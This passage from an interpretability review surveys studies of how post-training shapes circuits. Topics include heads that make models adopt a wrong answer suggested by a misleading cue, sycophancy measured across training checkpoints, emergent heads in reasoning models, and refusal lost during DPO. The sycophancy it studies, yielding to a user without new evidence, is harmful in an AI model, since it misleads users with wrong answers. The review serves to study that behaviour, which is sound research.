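- an example earlier in the prompt that gives the same question with a wrong answer.

For each model, they collected questions where a cue had changed the model's answer from the right one to the wrong one it suggested. They then patched the heads in a band of middle layers one at a time, replacing each head's output with its output from the prompt without the cue. They patched the eight most effective heads together on other questions. This reversed 92% of the changed answers in Llama-3.1-8B, 85% in Qwen-2.5-7B and 69% in Gemma-2-9B, while random sets of eight heads reversed at most 8%. The result for Llama may be slightly too high, because they had also used a fifth of its test cases to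 select the heads.

The four cues mostly rely on the same heads. When Gupta and colleagues selected heads using three cues and tested them on the fourth, the heads reversed 81 to 98% of changed answers in Llama and 60 to 75% in Gemma. But in Qwen-2.5-14B, eight heads reversed only 44%, so the mechanism seems to involve more heads there.

Gupta and colleagues tested whether post-training had put the behaviour into these heads' weights by copying the base model's query and output weights into the tuned model for six of the heads. For Llama-3.1-8B, the tuned model was the SFT version from Tulu-3, an open post-training recipe. On questions where another tuned model had given the suggested wrong answer, this version did so 80% of the time, compared with about 21% for the base model in the same chat format. If these weights had caused the difference, copying them should have lowered the rate towards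 21%, but the rate was 81 to 82%. In Gemma-2-2B, the rate fell from 100% to 95–99%. Copying the key and value weights in Tulu-3 made no difference either.

As a positive control, Gupta and colleagues copied weights in the other direction, from the SFT model into the base model. Copying only the MLPs of the first two layers raised the base model's rate from 21% to 57%, and copying the first 12 layers raised it to 90%. So copied weights can change this behaviour, and much of what SFT changed is in the early layers. But this control moved far more weights than six heads contain, so it doesn't show that the experiment could have detected a change in six heads. They conclude only that the weights copied from the six heads don't account for the difference, and leave open whether post-training changed the heads in other ways.

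### How chat format can hide a circuit

If the base model already has the heads, we would expect it to follow cues too. Several base models don't seem to follow them in chat format. The next table shows how often each model switched to the suggested wrong answer, counting only questions that both versions answered correctly without a cue.

| Model | Plain text, base → tuned | Chat format, base → tuned |
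|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 70% → 62% | 0% → 62% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 71% → 25% | 2% → 37% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75% → 58% | 0% → 48% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 33% → 43% | 19% → 77% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 51% → 19% | 46% → 14% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 25% → 8% | 20% → 15% |

In chat format, post-training appears to create the behaviour in the first four models. In plain text, it reduces the behaviour in Gemma-2-9B and Llama, makes no significant difference in Gemma-2-2B, and increases it by only 10 points in OLMo. The increase in OLMo is no longer significant when scoring uses the text the model writes rather than the logits of the answer letters.

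The first four base models answered only 11 to 16% of questions correctly in chat format, even without a cue. The comparison could therefore use only 31 to 51 questions per model, and the base model may have been right on many of them by luck. A model that always picks the same letter is sometimes correct and never switches, so its score of 0% would look like perfect resistance to cues even though it isn't really answering the questions.

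The same problem can affect any comparison of a base model with a chat model. A circuit for answering questions, refusing requests or following a user's opinion will look inactive if the base model can't do the task in the test's format. Fine-tuning then seems to have created a circuit that was already in the base model. Researchers should first check which questions both models can handle without the manipulation, and report how many remain.

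Using plain text for both models only partly solves the problem, because the tuned model may behave differently outside its usual format. A better design tests both models in both plain text and chat format, as *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) does in a study of decisions made in dialogues. If the base model shows the behaviour in plain text but not in chat format, fine-tuning may mainly have changed when a circuit is active. If the base model shows the behaviour in neither format but performs the task well, the case for a new circuit is much stronger. This design would also help to separate the effects of format and training on the opinion heads that Chen and colleagues compared.

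Changing the format doesn't always reverse the result. *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (2026) measured how well Qwen2.5 models agree with a reference ranking. The instruction-tuned model agreed with it better than the base model did at every size and in both formats, although chat format made the margins of two tuned models much larger.

### Switching the circuit on

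Gupta and colleagues also tested how much training the Llama base model needs to follow cues in chat format. They fine-tuned it on 200 general examples of an assistant answering requests, none of which contained a cue. They used low-rank adapters, a method that trains a small addition to each weight matrix. After 50 updates, the model gave the suggested wrong answer 86 to 94% of the time, depending on which examples they had drawn. The full SFT model, trained on 939,000 examples, did so 80% of the time on the same questions. When the 200 examples were about programming instead, the rate was still 81 to 91%.

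These questions had all fooled another tuned model, so the percentages are higher than they would be on ordinary questions. But 200 examples also had about the same effect as the full SFT on questions chosen without regard to any model's answers. The cue raised the suggested option's probability by 0.47, compared with 0.06 in the untrained base model in chat format.

The new behaviour relied partly on the eight heads found in Meta's tuned version of Llama. Patching them reversed 54 to 73% of the changed answers in the models trained on general examples, and 37 to 58% in those trained on code. Patching random sets of heads reversed at most 4%. The training also taught the model to answer multiple-choice questions in chat format, raising its accuracy without a cue from a few per cent to about 50%.

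An experiment without training gives better evidence that the circuit comes from pretraining. Gupta and colleagues placed eight ordinary dialogue turns before each question, and the base model gave the suggested wrong answer 69% of the time, up from 22%. Patching six heads reversed 53% of the answers that changed with the added turns. Since no weights changed, the base model must already have contained the heads and connections that produced this effect.

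The chat format of the added turns mattered. On 41 questions that the model answered correctly with either version of the added text, cues changed 46% of answers when the text was formatted as chat turns and none when it was formatted as plain questions and answers. The effect was much weaker in Gemma-2-2B, where cues changed 17% of answers with the chat format and none with the plain format. Gupta and colleagues had not planned this comparison beforehand.

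They also produced the behaviour by changing the base model's activations at a single layer. They took the average difference between the SFT and base models' activations at layer 12, on prompts without cues, and added it to the base model. The rate of suggested wrong answers rose from 18% to 87%, while a random direction of similar size had no effect. This shows that a simple shift is enough to activate the circuit, but it doesn't locate the weights responsible, because the added vector summarises everything that SFT changed in the first 12 layers.

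*Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (Gupta and Gupta, 2026) reverses the order of this test by finding a direction in the model's activations before DPO. The paper studies whether a model follows a document in the prompt that contradicts what it remembers. The direction is the model's average activations when it followed the document minus its average activations when it followed its memory. Adding this direction to the starting model reproduced 35% of the improvement that DPO later achieved. Subtracting it after DPO reduced how often the model followed the document to 43%, compared with 70% when a random direction was subtracted. The model also more often gave neither the document's answer nor the remembered one. Because the starting model was already instruction-tuned, the experiment shows that the direction existed before DPO, but not necessarily that it came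 from pretraining.

### Swapping attention between the DPO and RL checkpoints

Comparing a base model with a finished chat model can't separate the stages of post-training, so Gupta and colleagues compared checkpoints before and after the last stage, RL, in the Tulu-3 and OLMo-2 families. Cues raised the suggested option's probability more after RL in 12 of 13 comparisons, and 11 of these increases were significant after correction. The exception was Tulu-3-70B, where RL had changed the weights 45 times less than in the 8B model. The increases were typically small, at 0.01 to 0.12.

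To find out where the increase came from, they recorded one checkpoint's attention patterns and used them in the other checkpoint on the same prompts. They replaced the patterns in six middle layers, just below the first layer with a head that reads the cue (layers 10 to 15 in Tulu-3-8B and 12 to 17 in OLMo-2-7B). The receiving checkpoint computed everything else with its own weights. For suggested answers, M was 0.72 and 0.73 in the two directions in Tulu, and 0.61 and 0.62 in OLMo. The models still answered correctly when the question had no cue.

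Gupta and colleagues decided in advance that M for these layers must be more than twice as large as for any control set outside the circuit's middle and reader layers. Tulu failed this test because two random sets gave M between 0.63 and 0.74. Both sets contained layer 17, which holds the main head that passes the cue's effect on to the answer. Swapping layer 17 alone gave 0.68 and 0.64. In a second round, they excluded that layer from the controls and tested 20 new random sets per family in both directions. All 80 results were between −0.3 and 0.3. These controls are convincing, but the team decided to treat layer 17 separately only after seeing results on the same questions.

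Values of M don't add up like shares of a total. In Tulu, swapping the six middle layers gave an M of about 0.7 and swapping layer 17 gave nearly as much, but swapping both gave just under 0.9. Much of the effect probably passes through both, so an M of 0.7 for one part doesn't mean that only 0.3 remains for the others.

The swap shows that much of what RL changed affects the answer through attention in these layers, but not that RL changed the weights there. The donor's attention patterns depend on its residual stream, so a change in layer 5 could alter the patterns in layer 10, and the swap would carry that change over. Swapping only the queries, which help determine where each position attends, moved 0.54 to 0.57 of the difference in OLMo and 0.46 to 0.50 in Tulu, but queries also depend on earlier layers. Copying the weights of the six layers from one checkpoint to the other would test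 whether the change is in those layers.

*How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) also suggests that attention is important. It moved attention patterns between two prompts given to the same model and found that persuasion works mainly by redirecting a few heads to a different option. Its main heads in Llama and OLMo are in the same positions as the strongest heads that Gupta and colleagues found.

Gupta and colleagues list 13 preset criteria that their results did not meet, including some for tests other than the swap. Their log of these criteria has no external timestamps. In one case, they rescaled attention to the cue until one checkpoint's reader heads attended to it as often as the other's. They required M to reach 0.6 in all four tests, but it reached only 0.51 in one. When they tried the swap on kinds of cue they had held back, M was between 0.48 and 0.78 where there was a difference to explain,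 but one random control reached 0.47, above the limit of 0.3.

The circuit also explains much less outside multiple choice. When models answered open questions after a user stated a wrong belief, patching the heads reversed only 16% of changed answers in Gemma-2-2B and 7% in Llama, compared with up to 7% and 5% for random sets. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that their heads may overlap with general heads for selecting answer letters, which could explain why four different cues share them. The heads do have a role when a user challenges a correct answer. Patching them reversed 75% of retractions in Gemma and 44% in Llama, though Llama's result missed the preset target of 50%.

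### Changes in the late layers

In the study of misleading cues, copying the heads' weights had almost no effect. Zhou (2026), in *The Convergence Gap*, found a change that moves with the weights. Zhou measured how early in a model's layers the prediction settles, by converting the residual stream after each layer into probabilities for the next token and comparing them with the final ones:

KL(pₗ ‖ p_L) = Σₜ pₗ(t) log(pₗ(t) / p_L(t))

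where pₗ is the prediction after layer l and p_L the final prediction. The measure is zero when they are identical. In six pairs of models, the instruction-tuned version stayed further from its final prediction until later layers than the base model did.

For five of the pairs, Zhou then exchanged the MLP layers in the early, middle or late part of the network. The text stayed the same, and the copied layers processed the recipient's own activations. The table gives the average change in the measure over the last fifth of the layers.

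| Transplant | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned MLP layers into the base model | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.34 |
| Base MLP layers into the tuned model | −0.10 | −0.23 | −0.51 |

Transplanting the late MLP layers moved each model towards the other, while random changes of matching size had almost no effect (+0.003). The two sets of weights differ only because of post-training, so at least part of what it changed must be in those layers. The comparison doesn't show whether SFT, DPO or RL made the change.

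The layer boundaries are less certain. When Zhou repeated the experiment with windows of different widths and positions, putting the base model's late layers into the tuned model still had a clear effect (−0.63). Putting the tuned model's late layers into the base model had an effect of only +0.07, with a 95% interval that included zero. Swapping a window just before the late one also had an effect in the tuned model (−0.38), so the change isn't confined to the last layers.

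Prompt format also accounted for part of the original difference. On identical text, the gap between the tuned and base models was 1.18 when the tuned model received its chat format and 0.55 when it received plain text, a drop of more than half.

The measure describes how a prediction develops but gives little information about behaviour. Zhou therefore replaced the late MLP layers of the tuned Gemma 3 4B with those of the base model and had the tuned model write responses. Both late transplants had strong effects in Gemma 3 4B. In a blind comparison, the intact model's style as an assistant was preferred in 95% of cases. Accuracy on small sets of knowledge and reasoning questions changed little, which suggests that the late layers in this model affect the style of a response more than its content.

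The weaker effect in the base model could mean that the late layers need inputs from a tuned model. Zhou found that this is often the case in *Same Targets, Different Computation* (2026). In five pairs of models, Zhou replaced all the base model's late layers, including attention, with the tuned ones and measured how far the logits moved towards the token that the tuned model preferred. The average shift was 0.76 with the base model's early layers and 2.44 with the tuned model's early layers. A transplant into the base model would thus have shown less than a third of the effect that these layers have in their own model.

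No general correction can make up for this, because how much late layers depend on their own early layers varies between models. The late layers of OpenMath2, a version of Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on mathematics, worked about equally well with either set of early layers, with shifts of 3.43 and 3.28 on mathematical prompts. The dependence can differ even between models trained to produce the same responses. Zhou trained six such pairs, with one model in each pair responding to ordinary instructions, such as a request for a particular format, and the other to invented codes. In every pair, the late layers of the model trained on codes depended more on its own early layers.

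Researchers can measure this dependence without further training by testing the late layers with each model's early layers. If the late layers have little effect with the base model's early layers but a large effect with the tuned model's, the change depends on both parts. If they have little effect with either, that is much stronger evidence than a single failed transplant that the late layers don't carry the change.

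## What does post-training build or rewrite?

Most of the evidence so far suggests that components form in pretraining. For example, the heads that make a model follow misleading cues already exist in the base model, and post-training mainly changes when they are active. Behaviour on individual questions suggests a larger role for post-training. Two models from the same base can give in to users equally often but on different questions, so their averages are little help in predicting when either will give in.

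### How much a model yields, and on which questions

In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) studied sycophancy, the tendency to side with a user who offers no new evidence. They examined 741 checkpoints, 504 of them from pretraining. The checkpoints came from 30 lineages, each the series of checkpoints that leads to one released model.

Huang and Cai's main test used 240 short moral accounts, such as one by a person who put peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy. The user asked whether the action was wrong or acceptable. Huang and Cai wrote the model's first answer and ran each account with both answers, so that all checkpoints started from the same point. The user then stated an opinion, challenged the answer without offering an opinion ("Are you sure?"), or made a neutral remark. The model gave a second answer, which they scored by the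 probabilities of the two verdicts.

The neutral remark is necessary because models also change their answers without pressure. At the end of its first pretraining stage, Olmo 3 7B switched 46% of the time after a neutral remark. The amount of yielding is therefore a difference:

S = P(switch after a contrary opinion) − P(switch after a neutral remark)

averaged over the accounts and both first answers.

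In most lineages, the models were already sycophantic before post-training. K2-Horizon 3.7B was sycophantic at its first measured pretraining checkpoint. Apertus 8B was an exception, and its sycophancy score rose from 0.10 in the base model to 0.27 after SFT. Across 29 lineages, the score typically changed by 0.11, up or down, between the base and released models. Post-training therefore doesn't generally create sycophancy, although many people attribute it to training on human preferences.

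In Olmo 3 7B, the score jumped from 0.24 to 0.59 within the first 2,000 steps of mid-training, when instruction-like data entered the mix. The rate at which the model switched its answer rose from about 0.70 to 0.91 after a contrary opinion and fell from 0.46 to about 0.32 after a neutral remark. The fall accounts for about two-fifths of the increase in the score. Huang and Cai measured the jump with plain "User" and "Assistant" labels because the early checkpoints failed a comprehension check in chat format. They note that several features of training change together, so the timing alone doesn't identify the cause.

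The averages hide which accounts a model yields on. For each account, Huang and Cai calculated how much a contrary opinion changed the log-odds of switching, and they call the resulting list of 240 values an item map. Two checkpoints could have similar maps just because they waver on the same accounts without pressure. To control for this, they predicted the released model's map from an earlier checkpoint's responses without pressure, then added that checkpoint's own map to the prediction. The improvement is

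I = 1 − E(responses without pressure + map) / E(responses without pressure)

where E is the squared prediction error on accounts that they had not used to fit the prediction. I is 0 if the earlier map adds nothing and 1 if it removes all the remaining error.

For six released models from the Olmo 3 and Tülu-3 families, I was at most 0.15 with the base model's map, 0.85 to 0.98 with the map from the model's own DPO checkpoint, and at most 0.44 with the map from a sibling (a model with the same base but different post-training). Siblings can behave very differently. In one version of the peanut test, a contrary opinion raised the probability of switching from 0.12 to 0.94 in Hermes-3 but only from 0.49 to 0.60 in Meta's instruction-tuned model, though both come from Llama-3.1-8B.

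The high values for DPO checkpoints are expected if RL changed little, because only RL separates these checkpoints from the released models. The SFT checkpoints are better evidence of when the maps formed. In the Olmo 3 and Tülu-3 models, they scored 0.39 to 0.89 on a version of the measure that covers all 13 kinds of user remark, so much of the final map was often present after SFT. DPO supplied most of the rest. In OLMo-2 32B, however, most of the map formed during RL.

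These maps can help auditors find the accounts on which pressure affects a model most. For Tülu-3 70B, Huang and Cai picked out the 20% of accounts with the largest effect. Selecting accounts with the DPO checkpoint identified 90% of these, and selecting with a sibling model identified 50%, compared with 20% for random selection. Selecting the accounts on which the model switched most without pressure identified none.

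### Models that skip SFT

The base model predicts much more when post-training is only RL. Huang and Cai tested five RL-Zero versions of Olmo 3 7B, each trained on different tasks. The table gives the base model's I, measured across all 13 remarks, for these versions and for the two that went through SFT and DPO.

| Released model | Plain labels | Chat format |
|---|---|---|
| RL-Zero, mathematics | 0.94 | 0.76 |
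| RL-Zero, code | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| RL-Zero, general | 0.81 | 0.20 |
| RL-Zero, mixed tasks | 0.58 | 0.16 |
| RL-Zero, instruction following | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| Instruct | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Think | 0.04 | 0.03 |

The result depends on what RL rewards. Training on mathematics or code may do little to change the model's responses to moral accounts, whereas training it to follow instructions could affect them directly. The exception is also much weaker in chat format, where the base model predicts little for the general, mixed and instruction-following versions. As with misleading cues, this could partly be because the base model handles the format poorly.

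### Does a new pattern need a new circuit?

An item map describes behaviour, so it is evidence about the strictest of the six senses of "already there", identical behaviour on each input. A new map doesn't necessarily mean new components, because post-training could leave the heads that read the user's opinion unchanged but alter the earlier layers that supply their inputs. The heads might then respond strongly after one account and weakly after another. A change in how firmly the model holds its answers is a less likely explanation, because the control for responses without pressure should remove most of its effect.

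The base model's low I also partly reflects how unstable the maps are during pretraining. In the OLMo, Apertus and SmolLM3 models, one pretraining checkpoint typically gave an I of only 0.01 to 0.13 for the next. A base model whose map predicts so little of its neighbours' maps could hardly predict the map after SFT and DPO. Neighbouring checkpoints during post-training of the OLMo and Tülu-3 models gave an I of 0.65 to 0.99. In these lineages, post-training may have stabilised a pattern that was still shifting rather than replaced an established one.

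K2-Horizon is a clearer case of replacement. Its maps were fairly stable during mid-training, with typical values of 0.60 and 0.43 for its two sizes, but the mid-training maps predicted little of the final maps.

Some information about the final map may already be in the base model's activations. Adding a linear probe of those activations improved the prediction by 0.07 for the two Olmo 3 7B models and by 0.17 to 0.18 for the two 32B models. But probes of unrelated models also improved it, with the largest gain ranging from 0.03 to 0.11 depending on the target, so this is weak evidence that the base model contains a hidden version of the final map.

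### New heads in reasoning models

*Thinking Sparks!* (Park, Jeong and Kang, 2025) makes a more direct case for new components. Park and colleagues searched for the circuits that Qwen models use on problems from the AIME mathematics competition, before and after the models were trained to reason at length. The search estimates how much each connection affects the output, keeps the highest-scoring connections and removes any components left without one. They call a head emergent if it is in the circuit after this training but not before.

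The original 1.5-billion-parameter model had a circuit of 56 heads. SFT on written solutions added 34, and most of them stayed in the circuit until the end of training. GRPO, a form of RL that compares several responses to the same problem, added 19 or 20, depending on the training data. During GRPO, heads entered and left the circuit, and the number of new heads rose and fell with the reward.

Three features of this comparison make it hard to tell whether the heads are new. The original model was Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct, which had already gone through post-training, so the comparison doesn't directly test the pretrained base. Park and colleagues also derived each circuit from the opening of that model's own response, so the text differed between the two kinds of model. The original model might begin with "To determine" and the reasoning model with "Okay, so I have this problem", so some heads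 could differ because of writing style. Finally, the search uses a cut-off, so even a small change in a head's score can determine whether it is included in the circuit.

The ablation results are also mixed. Park and colleagues set several groups of heads to zero in two models that DeepSeek had trained on the written reasoning of its larger model R1. The table shows the percentage of problems solved in AIME 2024 and AMC, an easier competition.

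| Heads removed | 1.5B, AIME | 1.5B, AMC | 7B, AIME | 7B, AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0 | 66.2 | 40.0 | 81.9 |
| Emergent heads | 26.6 | 59.0 | 53.3 | 78.3 |
| Heads found only in the original model's circuit | 30.0 | 53.0 | 53.3 | 83.1 |
| Heads from a circuit for trivia questions | 0.0 | 0.0 | 50.0 | 79.5 |

AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so the smaller model's drop from 30.0 to 26.6% is a single problem. On AMC, removing heads from the old circuit did more damage than removing emergent ones. In the 7B model, removing any of the three groups raised the AIME score. These results don't show that the emergent heads enable the models to reason. Removing random sets of heads from the same layers would better show how much damage to expect.

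An experiment on the original model suggests that post-training makes new use of at least some existing heads. Park and colleagues took the heads that emerged during SFT and multiplied their outputs in the original model by 1.3. The model's score rose on one mathematics test but fell on AIME, so these heads could already affect its answers before SFT. They conclude that GRPO improves the use of existing pathways instead of building entirely new ones.

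### Old components, new connections

Fine-tuning might also keep the components but change how they work together. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* that earlier studies underestimated such changes because they chose tasks the pretrained model could already do. They fine-tuned Pythia-1.4B on five kinds of mathematics problem that it mostly got wrong. Full fine-tuning raised its accuracy from 18% to 79% on adding and subtracting numbers up to 300, and from 16% to 92% on continuing a sequence.

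Wang and colleagues searched for a circuit at each checkpoint, keeping the top 5% of connections, and measured the rate of change as

Δ = (1/n) Σₜ (changes between checkpoints t and t + 1) / (size of the initial circuit)

where n is the number of intervals between checkpoints. In the three tasks they report in most detail, the rate was two to three times as high for connections as for components. They conclude that fine-tuning forms a new circuit mainly by reorganising connections.

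Part of this difference comes from how the method counts. Pythia-1.4B has 408 heads and MLP layers, and about 80,000 pairs of them are in different layers. Even with one connection per pair, 5% is about 4,000 connections, or roughly 20 per component. A component that lost 19 of its 20 connections would still count as unchanged. The measure also counts a connection twice if it drops just below the threshold and then returns.

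The changes seem to matter for learning. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the model again, giving more trainable parameters to the five layers whose connections had changed most. On numbers up to 300, this version reached 82.7%, compared with 77.5% when the extra parameters went to five random layers.

To check that the search finds a real circuit before fine-tuning, they compared the pretrained model with a randomly initialised one. They altered 10 to 90% of the prompts, for example by changing a number, and searched for the circuit again. The old and new circuits overlapped much more in the pretrained and fine-tuned models than in the random one, so architecture alone doesn't explain why the pretrained model's circuit is stable.

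But the circuit's stability doesn't show that it does arithmetic correctly. The pretrained model still got most answers wrong, so the circuit might, for instance, read the numbers and produce another number without calculating the right one. Its faithfulness of 77 to 100% doesn't settle this, because faithfulness measures how closely the circuit matches the model it came from, mistakes included.

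The residual stream already links the layers, so a "new" connection is an existing one that has become important enough to pass the threshold. The best description of the Pythia evidence is that the model combines old components in a new way, which gives it an ability it lacked.

### Wrappers and instruction vectors

*Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* (Jain, Kirk et al., 2024), an influential earlier paper, gives fine-tuning a much smaller role. It studies small transformers whose abilities were known in advance. In one experiment, the researchers built a program for counting one letter directly into a model's weights, then fine-tuned the model to count another. In every fine-tuning text, the second letter's count exceeded the first's by the same number, so the model could keep its old counter and add a constant.

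Jain and colleagues call such an addition a wrapper. After fine-tuning, the model appeared to have lost its original ability, but removing a few weights or neurons, or training for a few steps on the original kind of data, could restore it. They found similar effects in models that had learned to count during pretraining and in a model trained on simple children's stories.

These experiments are good evidence that an old circuit can survive when the behaviour disappears, but they don't show that fine-tuning never builds anything substantial. Jain and colleagues designed the tasks so that a useful ability already existed, and they used learning rates well below those of pretraining. Their definition of an ability is also broad, requiring only that a linear probe can read the correct output from some layer. Long post-training on tasks that the base model can't do may have different effects.

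Work on instruction following suggests that post-training does something between adding a thin wrapper and building a new circuit. In *Patches of Nonlinearity*, Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026) compared the base, SFT and DPO versions of OLMo-2. They gave the models the same word with different instructions, such as to state an adjective's antonym or its comparative form. They then copied the activations at the last token of the instruction into a prompt that contained the word but no instruction. In all three versions, this raised the correct answer's rank among next tokens. A linear probe could also identify the task from these activations with more than 98% accuracy. The base model therefore already forms what the paper calls instruction vectors.

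Bigoulaeva and colleagues then traced how information travels from the instruction to the answer in the 1-billion-parameter versions. Different instructions used nearly the same heads in the early layers but different heads in later layers. The researchers conclude that the vector selects which later circuit handles the question, and that the base model gains this ability only through instruction tuning.

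The second conclusion is less secure than the first because the tracing only follows the tokens each head attends to most, without any intervention. The paper also describes the shared early heads and differing later ones as a general pattern, not one specific to the tuned models. The base and tuned models differ more clearly in where the vectors have their effect. For antonyms, the most effective combinations of three layers usually included layers 0 and 1 in the base model, and layer 14 or 15 in the tuned ones. Instruction tuning could have added a selection mechanism or moved an existing one.

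They also found that copying the activations of two layers together often had a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects, much as the transplanted induction circuit worked well only together with layer 0. If fine-tuning activates one of two components that interact this way, testing them one at a time would make both look new.

### Small changes in probability

The choice of output measure can also create apparent changes. *Ghost Heads Across Training* (2026) followed Olmo 3 7B through pretraining, mid-training and RL-Zero with two kinds of activation patching. Greedy patching measures whether a head restores the model's single most probable answer. Distributional patching measures a head's effect on the probabilities of all possible answers. This is different from a distributional test that compares the scores of all heads in two models.

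Suppose an altered prompt gives the correct answer a probability of 0.40 and a wrong one 0.41. Patching one head swaps these values. The head has then fully restored the correct answer by the greedy measure, although each probability moved by only 0.01. The paper calls heads with a large greedy effect and almost no distributional effect ghost heads. They were most common just after the training objective changed and became rarer as each phase went on. A researcher who used only greedy patching soon after a change of objective could mistake ghost heads for new components.

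The paper also compares how often the model solves a problem in one attempt and in at least one of 32 attempts. The 32-attempt score levelled off during pretraining, and RL-Zero raised only the single-attempt score. A high 32-attempt score doesn't require a reliable mechanism, however. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)³²

which is already 97% for p = 0.1. On such a problem, RL could make the model much more reliable with hardly any visible effect on the 32-attempt score.

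RL-Zero did not bring back the ghost heads. Two further tests, adding noise and reranking answers with a verifier, suggested that it shifted the whole model slightly instead of reorganising individual circuits. This might help explain why *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* found almost the same head-score distributions before and after fine-tuning, even though the models behave differently. Many small changes can affect the output without making any one head stand out.

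*Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (Harrasse, Lan and colleagues, 2026) also looked for changes in the model as a whole. The researchers recorded activations at the end of each sentence of written reasoning and described them as switching between a few states. In all four pairs of models, the next state was more predictable in the reasoning model than in the original. On a scale where 0 means that every next state is equally likely, the score rose from 0.39 to 0.61 in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B but only from 0.55 to 0.60 in the 32B pair. Harrasse and colleagues suggest that RL strengthens structure the base model already has. But three of their four reasoning models learned by imitating R1's written reasoning, so most of the evidence doesn't test RL directly.

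### Differences that appear only after more training

The studies so far look for traces of an earlier training stage in the model it produced. But an earlier stage can also affect how the model responds to later training, even when no difference is visible beforehand. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) started with an OLMo-2-1B checkpoint from 49 billion tokens into pretraining. They made six copies and trained each on another 500 million tokens from a different source, such as web pages, mathematics or safety text. The safety text contained harmful scenarios, unsafe draft responses and critiques of them. All six copies then received the same SFT and DPO.

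After SFT, the copies were within about one percentage point of each other on instruction following, refusal of harmful requests and general ability. DPO then made all of them refuse less often, but by different amounts. The table compares the web and safety copies on three sets of harmful requests, averaged over three training runs.

| Test | Refusals lost, web text | Refusals lost, safety text |
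|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 11.7 points | 8.4 points |
| BeaverTails | 33.0 points | 27.8 points |
| XSTest | 51.9 points | 35.7 points |
| Average | 32.2 points | 24.0 points |

The same happened with RL when Lu and colleagues trained both copies with GRPO to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Both reached about 59% accuracy, but the web copy's refusal rate fell by 16.9 points and the safety copy's by 6.1. Neither DPO nor GRPO targeted refusal, so the loss was a side effect in both cases.

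The position of the safety text mattered too. In another experiment, two copies received the same web and safety texts in opposite orders during pretraining. DPO reduced refusal by an average of 20.9 points when the safety text came last and 35.9 points when it came first.

The effect may be small in models with a normal amount of pretraining. When Lu and colleagues added the same 500 million tokens to later checkpoints, the difference between the web and safety copies fell from 9.1 points at the 49-billion-token checkpoint to 3.0 at 504 billion and about 0.5 at 4 trillion. The 3.0 figure is very uncertain, with a standard deviation of 4.5 points between runs. The safety copy also refused more harmless requests, so it had kept a general tendency to refuse rather than better judgement about harm.

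In OLMo-2-1B's John and Mary circuit, the effect of late pretraining was visible before post-training. Here, comparing refusal after SFT would have shown no effect of the safety text, while comparing it after DPO would have shown an effect of 8 points. Both results are correct, because the 8 points depend on the late pretraining text and DPO together and can't be attributed to either stage alone.

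The three-model comparison hides such interactions because it counts them as effects of the later stage. For the hypothetical head that finds the user's question, it attributes the whole rise of 0.61 to fine-tuning, although 0.58 of that comes from the interaction between pretraining and fine-tuning.

The scores give no reason to prefer an equal split of the 0.58 to any other. They can show the effect of one stage with the other held fixed, such as how much fine-tuning adds to this base model. Lu and colleagues measured such an effect by changing the late pretraining text and keeping all later training the same. Huang and Cai compared sibling models with the same base and different post-training, but the siblings differ in data, training methods and length of training all at once.
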